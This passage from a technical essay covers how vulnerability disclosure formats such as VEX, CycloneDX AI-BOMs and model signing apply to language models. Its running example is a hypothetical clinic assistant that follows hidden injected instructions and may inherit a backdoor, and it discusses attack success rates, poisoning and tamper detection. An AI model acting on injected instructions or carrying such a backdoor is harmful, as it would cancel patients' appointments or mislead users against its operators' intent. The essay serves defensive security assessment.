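Suppose the publisher of Alder-8B releases version 1.1, which follows hidden instructions in 2% of tests, compared with 40% for version 1.0. The publisher should recommend the update, but calling version 1.1 "fixed" would lead a tool such as DefectDojo to deactivate the finding, which would hide the remaining flaw. It would be more accurate to call both versions "affected" and give the update as the recommended action for version 1.0.

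In the backdoor experiments by Zhan and colleagues, a developer who tested the smallest model only with the trigger at the earliest point in a task could have declared the flaw fixed too soon. The 100 clean results give a correct upper bound of 2.95% for that position, but the observed rate in the main tests was 8%.

An application can have a fix tied to a specific version even when its model doesn't. GitLab, for example, has releases that correct the prompt injection flaw. If the contractor added the ownership check to the booking tool in version 3.2 of the assistant, it could mark that version "fixed" for a flaw defined as cancelling other patients' appointments, and customers could compare version numbers as usual. The contractor could also replace the model with one from an unrelated base, which would remove a backdoor specific to Alder-8B but might introduce other flaws.

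Version ranges are risky for models. A customer who reads that version 1.1 fixed a flaw will probably assume that version 1.2 is safe too. For OpenSSL that is reasonable, because developers keep the length check in later releases and can test that it still works. But retraining can change weights throughout a model, and even harmless training data can weaken its refusals, so a later release may bring the flaw back. The author should therefore test and list each version separately. The CycloneDX 1.6 schema lets an author mark a version as "unknown", for instance if nobody has investigated it yet.

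### When the model changes but its name doesn't

Even a well-tested statement is useful only if readers can tell which model it covers. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* notes that publishers don't always version models the way developers version software packages. On a site such as Hugging Face, the version may be a commit hash, a tag or a branch. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the repository, but a branch changes whenever the publisher uploads new files to it. A statement about the `main` branch could therefore cover weights that didn't exist when the author signed it.

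Under the guide, an author can also identify each quantised file separately, so the contractor could give `clinic-desk-8b` and `clinic-desk-8b-q4` different statuses if their test results differed.

Providers of hosted models often offer both an alias, which points to the current model, and dated snapshot names, which are meant to keep pointing to the same version. If the clinic used a hosted model through an alias called `example-chat`, a statement that `example-chat` is "not affected" would also cover every model the provider later put behind that name.

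Vens is a tool that uses language models to prioritise vulnerabilities. Its *Limitations* documentation warns that providers silently update their hosted models and that settings meant to make answers repeatable don't fully do so. A change in test results may therefore reflect a new model, random variation or both.

A statement about a dated snapshot such as `example-chat-2026-09-01` is more likely to stay accurate, but the provider might still change the filters or instructions around the model without renaming the snapshot. If only the alias is available, the author can limit a statement to a period, because CISA allows dates and date ranges as product identifiers. A statement for September would remain accurate, but the clinic would need another one for October.

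Even the exact version may not be enough to show who is affected. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to remedy a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it. Most reporting systems either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or products such as the programming tool Cursor. If a flaw appears through only one of these routes, a statement that leaves out the route could mislead people who use another.

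Providers also retire old snapshots. This takes the flawed version out of use, but customers then have to move to another model, which may have the same flaw, and nobody outside the provider can repeat the original tests. The publisher of Alder-8B can't take version 1.0 out of use, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

### A statement the contractor could sign today

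Suppose the contractor tries 600 attacks on version 3.1 of the assistant with its filter on, and 12 succeed. The success rate is 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.2% if the tests were independent. The contractor could replace its "under investigation" statement with the following one, which uses these invented results and invented names.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
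  "components": [{
    "bom-ref": "assistant",
    "type": "application",
    "name": "clinic-assistant",
    "version": "3.1"
  }],
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "id": "EXLAB-2026-004",
    "description": "Alder-8B 1.0 often follows instructions hidden in text that it receives as data.",
    "recommendation": "Require staff to approve every booking and cancellation. Do not add documents from outside the clinic to the index.",
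    "workaround": "Staff approval limits unwanted calendar changes. It does not prevent misleading answers.",
    "analysis": {
      "state": "exploitable",
      "response": ["can_not_fix", "workaround_available"],
      "detail": "12 of 600 attacks succeeded (2.0%, 95% upper bound 3.2%). We tested clinic-desk-8b-q4 2.1 with input filter 1.4 and system prompt 7, without staff approval. Testers did not adapt their attacks to the replies.",
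      "firstIssued": "2026-11-16T09:00:00Z",
      "lastUpdated": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z"
    },
    "affects": [{
      "ref": "assistant",
      "versions": [{ "version": "3.1", "status": "affected" }]
    }]
  }],
  "declarations": {
    "claims": [{
      "target": "assistant",
      "predicate": "12 of 600 prompt-injection attacks succeeded.",
      "evidence": ["injection-tests"]
    }],
    "evidence": [{
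      "bom-ref": "injection-tests",
      "description": "Prompt-injection tests of clinic-assistant 3.1",
      "created": "2026-12-03T17:00:00Z",
      "expires": "2027-03-03T17:00:00Z"
    }]
  }
}
```

In CISA's terms, this is an "affected" statement with an action the clinic can take immediately. The contractor includes the test conditions because a different filter or system prompt could change the result. It also discloses that the testers didn't adapt their attacks, so the clinic knows that a determined attacker might succeed more than 3.2% of the time.

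The expiry date is in a separate evidence record because neither CISA's requirements nor the `analysis` section of CycloneDX has a field for it. Software that reads only the analysis will miss the date. That does little harm here because the alert stays open, but a "not affected" statement would keep the alert closed even after the tests went out of date. The contractor would need to change such a statement back to "under investigation" when the evidence expired, or sooner if it changed the model, the filter or the system prompt, and leave it there until it had run new tests.

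The three-month limit is a judgement that the test results can't settle. The single status is also a compromise, because a clinic that already requires staff approval faces less risk than one that doesn't, but both run version 3.1 and so share a status under CISA's rule. The contractor could describe the difference in the text or sell the two configurations as separately named products.

### Should VEX include success rates?

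If every supplier were this candid, most products built on language models would be listed as "affected" by prompt injection indefinitely, and people soon ignore an alert that never goes away. If the statements also gave the attack success rate and a few conditions, a clinic could distinguish an assistant that can only suggest appointments, where attacks succeed 2% of the time, from one that can cancel them, where attacks succeed 40% of the time.

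Several proposals would draw finer distinctions than "affected" and "not affected". *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) replaces the plain "affected" status with "Affected: Mitigated" and "Affected: Requires Review". These two statuses would help a security team sort its alerts, but "mitigated" could describe a filter that stops half of all attacks or one that stops nearly all.

CycloneDX announced a larger change for version 2.0, due in autumn 2026 with approval by Ecma International expected in December. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with an eight-point scale, from the component being present to attackers having exploited the flaw in the wild. Authors can attach evidence and a confidence level to their conclusions, and one document can hold conflicting assessments by a supplier and an independent party, which would suit disagreements about models well. But the scale describes how far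 exploitation has progressed, so an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts could get the same rating as one that works every time.

AIVEX, another proposed extension to CycloneDX, would add fields for a model's origin, the ways an attacker can reach it while it runs, its role in safety and its life-cycle stage. Its designer, security architect Devashri Datta, said the CycloneDX working group was actively considering it, according to SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat*. These fields would cover some of the conditions that matter to the clinic, but they don't include the number of tests or the share of attacks that succeeded.

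There are good reasons to keep the status simple. A scanner must either show or hide an alert, and a rate alone doesn't determine which. Rates from different suppliers may not be comparable, since one may have tested with a list of old prompts and another with people hired to attack the product for a week. The supplier with the weaker test would probably report the lower rate. If customers' tools closed every alert below 1%, a supplier could get under that threshold by padding its test set with attacks that never work.

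The better compromise is to keep the four statuses and attach the rates as structured evidence. "Not affected" would still mean that the flaw can't cause harm in the product, for a checkable reason, and a low attack success rate alone would never justify it. The evidence would need standard fields for the number of tests and successes, the source of the attacks, whether the attackers adapted, the exact configuration and the expiry date. In CycloneDX 1.7, the contractor had to put most of this into free text, which a program can't reliably use.

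With such fields, each customer could set its own rule for handling "affected" products. The clinic might postpone action for 90 days if adaptive testing put the upper bound below 1% and staff had to approve every change to the calendar. A hospital that used the same assistant to pass on questions about medication could take the assistant out of service based on the same statement.

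## What evidence can stand behind a statement?

The contractor has told the clinic that 12 of 600 attacks on its assistant succeeded, but the clinic has no evidence for this beyond the contractor's statement. Customers of ordinary software have had the same trouble verifying claims of "not affected". For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who worked with SBOMs and surveyed 65. One interviewee, a developer and security researcher, saw no way to confirm a VEX statement because it is "very, very hard to prove a negative". A customer could disprove the statement only by writing a working exploit, which might make things worse. Another interviewee, who used to work on the attacking side, warned that hackers can combine several flaws that each look unexploitable.

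Thirteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned the lack of ways to check an SBOM's integrity, and one described how a release engineer might alter an SBOM at the last minute because the customer would otherwise reject the product. About half of the survey respondents agreed that a supplier's reputation was important for judging whether to trust its SBOM.

CISA's 2023 requirements specify what a VEX statement must contain. They also let authors derive VEX information from SBOMs, security advisories and change-management systems, so much of the process can be automated. They require the author to give a reason, but not proof. *Signal in the Noise*, a January 2026 review by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), still found VEX "more like a promise than a practice".

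Researchers have tried several ways of attaching evidence to statements. The evidence can support a claim that the contractor wrote a record, that the clinic's file is the one the contractor tested, or that the model in the file resists an attack. Most of the work so far addresses the first two claims.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs the hash with a private key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signature comes in a bundle with the public key or certificates needed to check it. The clinic can compute the hash of its own copy and compare it with the signed hash. If they match, the copy has not changed since the holder of the key signed it.

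An attacker who stole a private key could sign anything with it, so the signing system Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The contractor would log in with an existing account, receive a short-lived certificate and use it to sign the model. Sigstore would record the signature in a public log. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification adapts this method to AI. The signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's directory, so checking it would also reveal a change to Python code stored beside the weights.

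A signature protects operators only if they check it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to arrange the check themselves when a server downloads a model. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures before a workload starts, if the operator has labelled the workload for checking.

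A Sigstore signature also doesn't show where a copy came from. If the contractor uploaded the same signed model to two sites, the signatures would be identical, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out for software packages. The clinic could confirm who signed the model, but not that its copy came from the download location in the bill of materials.

A more serious limit for tracing inherited flaws is that a signature becomes invalid when the model changes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each change requires a new hash and a new signature. The Alder-8B publisher's signature therefore can't be used to verify `clinic-desk-8b-q4`. The contractor could sign that file, but the signature would prove only that the contractor had issued it, and it would be just as valid if the contractor had inserted a backdoor.

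### Recomputing a quantised file

Somebody else can check that a quantised file is a faithful conversion of the original weights by repeating the conversion and comparing the results byte by byte. Developers of ordinary software do something similar with reproducible builds, in which independent parties rebuild a program from its source code. In continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release came out identical.

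Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. Two had no weight file. None of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no repository fully described the software build used for quantising. GGUF has no field for this, and only 19 model cards named the release of the conversion tool.

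The build matters because quantising involves many small calculations whose rounding can differ between computers. For example, some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and so change the bytes in the file.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any file in Q4_K_M, the format of the clinic's model. After they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting, not the tool's default, that gave the same output on all the platforms they tested with almost no loss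 of quality.

The clinic's contractor quantised the model itself, so it could easily record these details and sign them with the hashes of both files. An independent laboratory with access to `clinic-desk-8b` could then confirm that `clinic-desk-8b-q4` was produced from it as recorded.

Without an exact match, a tester could look for differences too large to be rounding errors. Liu and Tsai found that this method detects changes scattered evenly through the weights if there are enough of them, but it missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words. An exact match doesn't prove that the model is safe, because somebody could have prepared the original weights to turn malicious once quantised. An honest conversion would then reproduce the malicious model exactly.

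### Signed links between data, code and weights

A signature on one file doesn't connect the file to its ancestors. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a "trusted" AI-BOM in which signed records refer to each other by hash. For the clinic's model, the contractor would work through these steps:

1. Sign a record of the booking conversations, with their hash, source and licence.
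2. Sign a record of the training code, with its own SBOM.
3. Sign a record of the training run that refers to both.
4. Sign a record of the resulting weights that refers to the training run.
5. Sign a record of the deployed system that refers to the weights and to the code that runs them.

The clinic could then follow the chain from its deployed system back to the conversations. The chain also works in the other direction. An ordinary SBOM of the assistant wouldn't list a library that the contractor had used only for training, but if somebody found a flaw in that library, the signed records would lead from it to the model.

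TAIBOM can show that a component has not changed since someone signed it. Safronov and colleagues present this as a way to detect data poisoning, but it detects only changes made after signing. If a patient had planted malicious examples in the old booking conversations, the contractor would have signed them along with the rest, and every later check would succeed. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the chain depends on honest data providers and signers.

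When a dataset would take too long to hash in full, Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample. But a random 1% sample would miss a change confined to ten blocks about 90% of the time. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against poisoning, which can succeed with a small number of examples however large the dataset.

TAIBOM also has no procedure yet for withdrawing records when somebody discovers a compromised component. After a disclosure about Alder-8B, the signatures on all its descendants would still be valid, and the clinic would need some other way to learn that it should no longer rely on them.

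Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how well such records work in practice. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, they extended CycloneDX with hashes of the model, the software container and the output, along with details of the computer the model ran on. Their software collects this information before, during and after a job, then signs the resulting record. The clinic could use such a record to check which model and container produced a set of test results.

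Radanliev and colleagues used the records to rebuild the software for data-analysis jobs in four secure research environments. They report 98.7% fidelity, and most of the difference came from operating-system libraries missing from the original record. In a further test, the rebuilt containers were identical at three of four sites. When they matched components from 17 workflows against vulnerability databases, 96.2% of the reported matches were correct and the system found 91.4% of the true ones. It also cut analysts' time per check from 110 minutes to 41.

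These figures concern records and software packages. The main test case was a model that predicts cancer outcomes from tables of data, and nobody tested how it behaves under attack. The sample record also wrongly gives the model the component type `ai-model`, whereas CycloneDX uses `machine-learning-model`. The project's own checker accepts any text in that field, but a strict CycloneDX validator should reject the record. A valid signature wouldn't help, since it would only confirm who produced the record.

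### Records of what the software did

Signed files can't show whether an application ever runs a vulnerable function. The framework in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* tries to establish this by observing the application. It works in six steps:

1. Record and sign the starting conditions, including the hashes of the model and container, the versions of the prompts, the addresses of the tools and the security rules.
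2. Run the application while small monitoring programs log the libraries it loads, the tools it calls, its network connections and its privileges.
3. Match the components in the SBOM and AI-BOM to known vulnerabilities.
4. Decide whether each vulnerable component is present, whether the application activated it and whether the security rules would allow an attack.
5. Issue a signed VEX statement in the CSAF format, with a hash of the run-time evidence.
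6. Repeat the run from the recorded starting conditions and check that it leads to the same statement.

The status is "affected" only if all three conditions in the fourth step hold. For example, suppose a tool connector contains a flawed web library that can be attacked only through an outgoing connection, and the network rules block all such connections. Under the framework, the application is "not affected". If the operator later allows outgoing connections and the application uses them, the same component becomes "affected".

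The researchers tested the framework on about 10,000 component entries, some from public container images and others from artificial dependency graphs that imitate AI applications with 50 to 5,000 components. The framework produced up to 42% fewer false positives than ordinary matching of SBOM entries to CVE numbers. Its precision, the share of "affected" verdicts counted as correct, was 0.96, compared with 0.71 for ordinary matching. Its recall, the share of affected cases it found, was 0.92, compared with 0.88. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93, compared with 0.78.

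The researchers had no independent labels showing which flaws an attacker could really exploit, so these scores measure how closely trained classifiers matched answers derived from the framework's own rules. If a rule wrongly cleared a flaw, a classifier that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. The paper therefore presents the results as evidence of feasibility, not of accuracy in real deployments.

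Synthetic workloads also don't show how well the framework would work with the irregular behaviour of a real product. The clinic's assistant might load new filter weights once a month, so a week of monitoring could miss the call to `torch.load`. Real users send unexpected messages, and attackers look for parts of a program that normal use doesn't reach. Nobody tried to exploit the flaws that the framework had cleared, which would have been the most direct test.

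The 31% of AI-specific cases with a changed outcome is harder to interpret, because the paper is inconsistent about what the figure counts. One passage describes it as a share of AI-specific components, which is impossible if only 17% of those components had a known vulnerability, as the paper also reports. Another describes it as a share of vulnerability cases, but the paper also reports that run-time evidence cleared 54% of those. The exact percentage deserves less weight than the direction of the result, which is plausible because many flaws in AI software need a network connection or tool that a given application doesn't use.

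The framework's treatment of missing evidence is more worrying. When the researchers deleted some of the run-time records, its rules tended towards "not affected", which the paper calls conservative. For a customer, that result is the opposite of conservative, because an alert about a real flaw could be closed just because logs are missing. "Under investigation" would be a safer status when records are incomplete.

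The companion paper, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, handles this better. It divides the work among three software agents, which follow fixed rules and are not language models. One reconstructs the starting environment, one watches for changes while the program runs, and one assigns a status:

| Status | When the system assigns it |
|---|---|
| Not Affected | The flawed component is present, but the program can't reach it or doesn't use it |
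| Affected: Mitigated | The flawed code path exists, but controls in the environment reduce the risk |
| Affected: Requires Review | The program ran the flawed code, and a person must decide |
| Under Investigation | The run-time records are inconclusive or contradictory |

The two "affected" labels are not part of CISA's requirements, so another organisation's scanner may not support them. A tool such as DefectDojo would keep the finding active but lose the distinction between "mitigated" and "requires review". The system shows its verdicts to human reviewers but doesn't yet use them to block programs. It also can't yet import suppliers' own CSAF advisories. Its benchmark jobs included a logistic regression and a routine for merging tables, so the results offer little evidence about a chatbot.

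Neither system is much use for assessing Alder-8B's tendency to follow hidden instructions. Both start from flaws listed in vulnerability databases, and this one may never get a CVE number. If somebody added the flaw by hand, the model would be present and active whenever a patient sent a message. Run-time records could show that the model had called the booking tool to cancel an appointment, but not whether the patient wanted that or a hidden instruction had caused it. The records would be more useful for checking the safeguards. For instance, they could show that the booking tool had rejected every attempt to change another patient's appointment.

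AIVEX, the proposed CycloneDX extension, would add a different kind of context. *Moving Beyond Severity Scores* (Datta, 2026) starts from the difficulty organisations have in turning SBOMs and VEX documents into decisions they can defend. AIVEX's companion, a "safety relevance interpretation layer", covers the component's safety role and life-cycle stage, what harm a flaw could do, and how the deployment changes the risk. Security staff have to supply this information by hand, according to SecurityWeek, and AIVEX turns it into machine-readable advice such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor". AIVEX doesn't make the underlying VEX statement any easier to verify. Datta told SecurityWeek that two software companies were adopting the interpretation layer, but the magazine gave no independent confirmation.

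### Scanning and probing a model

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory turned to testing after finding documentation inadequate. They first designed a detailed AI-BOM and tried it on their laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of its questions required information that publishers had never released or that nobody could verify. Even a complete form didn't show how the listed parts might together create a vulnerability.

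In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe their next attempt, the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework. An automated scan can fill many of its 41 fields. The mandatory fields cover the model's identity, file hashes, file formats and whether the loading software blocked anything unsafe. Other fields record adapters, quantisation and the results of tests on the running model.

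The researchers demonstrated the scanner on a four-bit quantised copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scanner accepted a safetensors file with the right hash, blocked a file in a format that can carry code, and rejected a safetensors file in which the researchers had changed a single byte. This is good evidence that the file checks work as intended, though three files are a small test.

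A further test looked for contamination, meaning that particular text had been in the model's training data. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on, so the probe measured the probability it assigned to each of 30 samples. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.646 for contaminated data and 0.512 for the control. At a setting meant to allow false alarms on 5% of clean samples, it detected half of the contaminated ones, but it also flagged 26.7% in the control condition, where about 5% was expected. With so few samples, the excess may be due to chance.

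Nathanson and colleagues say such probes are for deciding what to investigate and noticing changes between versions, not for accepting a model. The AIRS fields that come closest to showing whether a model resists an attack are those for the success rates of backdoor triggers and jailbreaks. AIRS requires file hashes, but it only recommends backdoor results and makes jailbreak results optional. It does not cover hidden instructions that reach a model through an application's tools or documents, so an AIRS report on `clinic-desk-8b-q4` could be complete without addressing the clinic's main concern.

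### AI agents that draft justifications

Someone still has to turn the evidence into a status and a reason. For an ordinary library flaw, this can mean searching hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so suppliers have an obvious use for AI agents. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do this work. It contains 75 cases from 35 popular open-source projects in Go, Java and Python, each pairing a project with a CVE in one of its dependencies. Security experts spent about half an hour on each case and judged that the flaw affected the project in 22 of them. In the other 53 it did not, usually because the project never reached the vulnerable code.

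The agents received the project's code and the CVE number and had to find everything else themselves. They then chose a status and, for "not affected", one of four justifications. The table shows five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Affected cases found | "Affected" verdicts that were right | Correct status and justification | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 76.3% | 76.4% | $0.60 |
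| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 88.7% | 78.2% | $1.08 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.2% | 77.8% | 74.7% | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.2% | 74.6% | 76.0% | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.9% | 62.7% | 58.7% | $0.03 |

GPT-5.5 chose the right status most often, in 89.3% of cases, but answering "not affected" every time would have been right in 70.7%. The most dangerous mistake is to clear an affected product. GPT-5.5 did so in about six of the 22 affected cases, so roughly one in ten of its "not affected" verdicts was wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, about one in 19 of these verdicts was wrong, but it raised more false alarms.

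Developers have since released stronger models, so current agents probably do better. The human baseline is also imperfect, since reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the experts' initial labels and settled the rest by discussion. An agent that costs a dollar could reasonably write the first draft, especially if a second agent or a person rechecked every "not affected" result.

That review should cover the reason as well as the status. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models judging whether code is vulnerable relied on invented facts or faulty logic in 30.3% of their correct verdicts. Such errors would be harmful in a VEX statement. Suppose an agent correctly declared version 3.1 of the assistant "not affected" by the PyTorch flaw, but gave the reason as "component not present". The contractor might see no need to review the statement when a later version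 started to call `torch.load`.

VEX-Bench covers flaws in code, so its results don't show how well agents would judge a behavioural flaw. An agent can't read `clinic-desk-8b-q4` line by line the way it can read code. It could help by inventing attacks and running them, but its evidence would then be test results, like a human tester's.

### Checking somebody else's test results

The contractor can sign its report of 12 successes in 600 attacks and include the hash of the model it tested. The clinic would then know who made the claim and that it concerned the file on its own server. It still wouldn't know whether the contractor had run the tests honestly or chosen weak attacks.

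However, the clinic can attack its own copy of the assistant, so a measured rate is easier to check than the bare "not affected" that troubled Xia and colleagues' interviewee, which would require proving a negative. Even a small test can expose a serious understatement, though it can't confirm the exact rate. Suppose the clinic hires a tester to run 100 independent attacks of the same kind. If the true success rate is 2%, as the contractor reported, there is only about a 1.5% chance that six or more will succeed. If the true rate is 10%, that chance is about 94%.

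Repeating the contractor's attacks would show the clinic whether the contractor had reported its results accurately, while trying new ones would show whether it had chosen attacks that were too easy. Either comparison is fair only if the tester uses the configuration named in the contractor's statement and the contractor discloses its rule for counting an attack as a success. The contractor should share its attacks privately, because publishing them would let anyone use them against other clinics.

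A customer that can't repeat the tests might instead rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai mention this as another way to vouch for a quantised file. In principle, a contractor could also run its attacks in one to prove that the reported results came from this model and test set. The signed statement wouldn't show whether the attacks were any good, so an independent tester would still have to choose them.

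## Who has to supply these documents, and who does?

The clinic can check its contractor's test results only because the contractor disclosed them and the configuration it tested. Whether a supplier writes an AI-BOM or a VEX statement depends on what it knows, what it stands to gain and what the law requires.

### What each party can state

| Party | What it knows | What it can't see | What it could state |
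|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of Alder-8B | The model's training, ancestors and test results | Most of the products built on the model | The model's lineage, and the status of each release |
| Hosting hub | Every uploaded file, its history and its declared base model | Private models and running products | Which public models declare or appear to have Alder-8B as an ancestor |
| Contractor | The fine-tuning, quantisation, system prompt, filter and tools | How the publisher trained Alder-8B, and what each clinic has changed | The status of each version of the assistant |
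| Clinic | Its permissions, documents, staff procedures and incidents | Why the model behaves as it does | Whether its deployment meets the contractor's conditions |

One statement from the publisher could answer a question that hundreds of contractors would otherwise ask separately. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) lists fewer support calls as a reason to issue statements, but describes the decision as mainly a business one. A publisher that admits a flaw may lose customers to a rival that has the same flaw and says nothing. A small team that gives its model away may lack the time to write statements, as CISA acknowledges for many open-source projects.

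The publisher's statement can't settle the matter for the clinic. CISA warns readers not to assume that the status of an upstream component applies to the product that contains it. "Component not present" and "vulnerable code not present" can sometimes carry over, unless someone downstream reintroduces the faulty code. Even this exception is risky for behavioural flaws, because fine-tuning can create a weakness that the base model lacked. The contractor also has to check every component through which the flaw could have entered the product. If the assistant's main model and its input filter both descended from Alder-8B, clearing one would not clear the other.

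A hub such as Hugging Face is well placed to find undeclared descendants because it already stores the weights of base models and the public models made from them. It could run comparisons like Bin Adil and Aamir's across the whole site and warn the publishers of likely descendants. But the hub would have to pay for this, and a false match could harm a publisher's reputation. The hub would also miss `clinic-desk-8b-q4` if the contractor had never uploaded it.

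The contractor has the most to disclose and probably the most to lose by disclosing it, since a candid statement may win the clinic's trust or send the clinic to a competitor whose statement is vaguer. The clinic has little reason to publish anything about its own settings, because doing so could help an attacker, but the contractor needs to hear about incidents that only the clinic can see.

If a supplier doesn't issue VEX information, others can. CISA lists researchers, vulnerability coordinators, auditors and regulators among the possible issuers, but they may reach different conclusions from the supplier because they see less of the software.

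### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Companies that sell software in Europe will soon have less choice about whether to supply these documents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers commercially supplied software and hardware that connects to a device or network. The contractor counts as the assistant's manufacturer because it developed the assistant and markets it under its own name. A clinic that built an assistant only for its own use would probably have no duties under the Act, because it would not be supplying a product to anyone.

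From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA now recommends. The European Commission may later specify the format and contents. Until it does, a compliant SBOM could probably omit Alder-8B, because the Act defines an SBOM as a record of the components included in a product, and the assistant includes only a descendant of Alder-8B.

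The clinic may never see the SBOM, because the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it or give it to customers. The manufacturer keeps it in the technical documentation for the authorities, who can request it when they need it to check compliance.

Reporting duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to report it in three stages:

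1. an early warning within 24 hours
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, notes that a company can hardly meet a 24-hour deadline if it doesn't know which of its products contain the faulty component, so the reporting rules create a practical need for SBOMs more than a year before the law requires them.

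Behavioural flaws seem to fall under these rules. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and the definition doesn't require a CVE number or a faulty line of code. If somebody used a hidden instruction to cancel other patients' appointments, the contractor would probably have to report the flaw once it had reliable evidence of the attack.

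The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. ENISA's reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so manufacturers need their own evidence of it. The assessment could be slow for a language model, because a wrongly cancelled appointment may result from an attack or just a mistake.

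After learning of an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must also inform affected users, where appropriate in a structured, machine-readable format. A VEX statement would be suitable, but the Act doesn't require one.

Flaws that nobody has exploited yet get less publicity. From December 2027, manufacturers must publish information about a vulnerability once a security update is available. If no update removes a behavioural flaw, the manufacturer may never have to publish information about it. The clinic might still learn of it from the user instructions, which must mention known circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

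### A penalty for candour?

From December 2027, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", so the contractor's statement that 12 of 600 attacks succeeded could become a legal problem. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. The assistant's flaw fits this definition fairly well, and the contractor has recorded it in CycloneDX with the state `exploitable`.

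Under a strict reading, hardly any product built on a language model could be sold. The Act allows some flexibility, because the requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. The contractor could argue that the assistant is acceptable if staff approve every change to the calendar, but an authority might disagree.

A supplier might decide it is safer not to test, since it can't know about a flaw it never looked for. The Act partly addresses this by requiring effective and regular security tests. But a supplier could still choose weak tests, or declare "not affected" because it has a filter, even if some attacks get past it. Authorities could discourage this by accepting well-documented residual risks and treating unsupported claims of "not affected" more harshly. Under the Act, notifying the authorities of an exploited vulnerability doesn't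 by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, but this protection doesn't cover a VEX statement for customers.

### Does the Act cover open-weight models?

It is uncertain whether weights published on their own count as software. The European Union defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code", and a file of learned numbers doesn't obviously fit that definition. The question matters less for the assistant, which contains weights but is plainly a software product.

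If weights do count, the publisher's duties depend on whether it supplies them commercially. A free and open-source component meant for other companies' products is on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it. Monetising includes selling the component, charging more than cost for technical support, and using the software to draw customers to a platform with paid services. A company that gave Alder-8B away and sold hosted access to it might fall under the Act, while a university group that only published the weights probably wouldn't.

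An open-weight model isn't necessarily free and open-source software in this sense. The definition requires the publisher to share the source code openly, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. A release without training code, or with a licence that forbids certain uses, may not qualify.

The Act has lighter rules for "stewards", organisations that support open-source software on a sustained basis without being its manufacturer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law criticises the Commission for not clarifying that organisations providing only incidental support are exempt. A hub doesn't supply a product merely by hosting it, so Hugging Face wouldn't be responsible for Alder-8B just because people download it there.

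If Alder-8B's publisher has no duties, more of the work falls on the contractor, who must exercise due diligence even with free components. The Act suggests several checks:

- looking for the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules
- reviewing the component's history of security updates
- searching public vulnerability databases
- carrying out additional security tests

The first three checks would reveal little about Alder-8B. A model outside the Act has no CE marking under it, version 1.0 may never have had an update, and a flaw without a CVE number may be missing from the databases, so the contractor is left with testing. The contractor must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years, but the publisher may abandon the model long before then.

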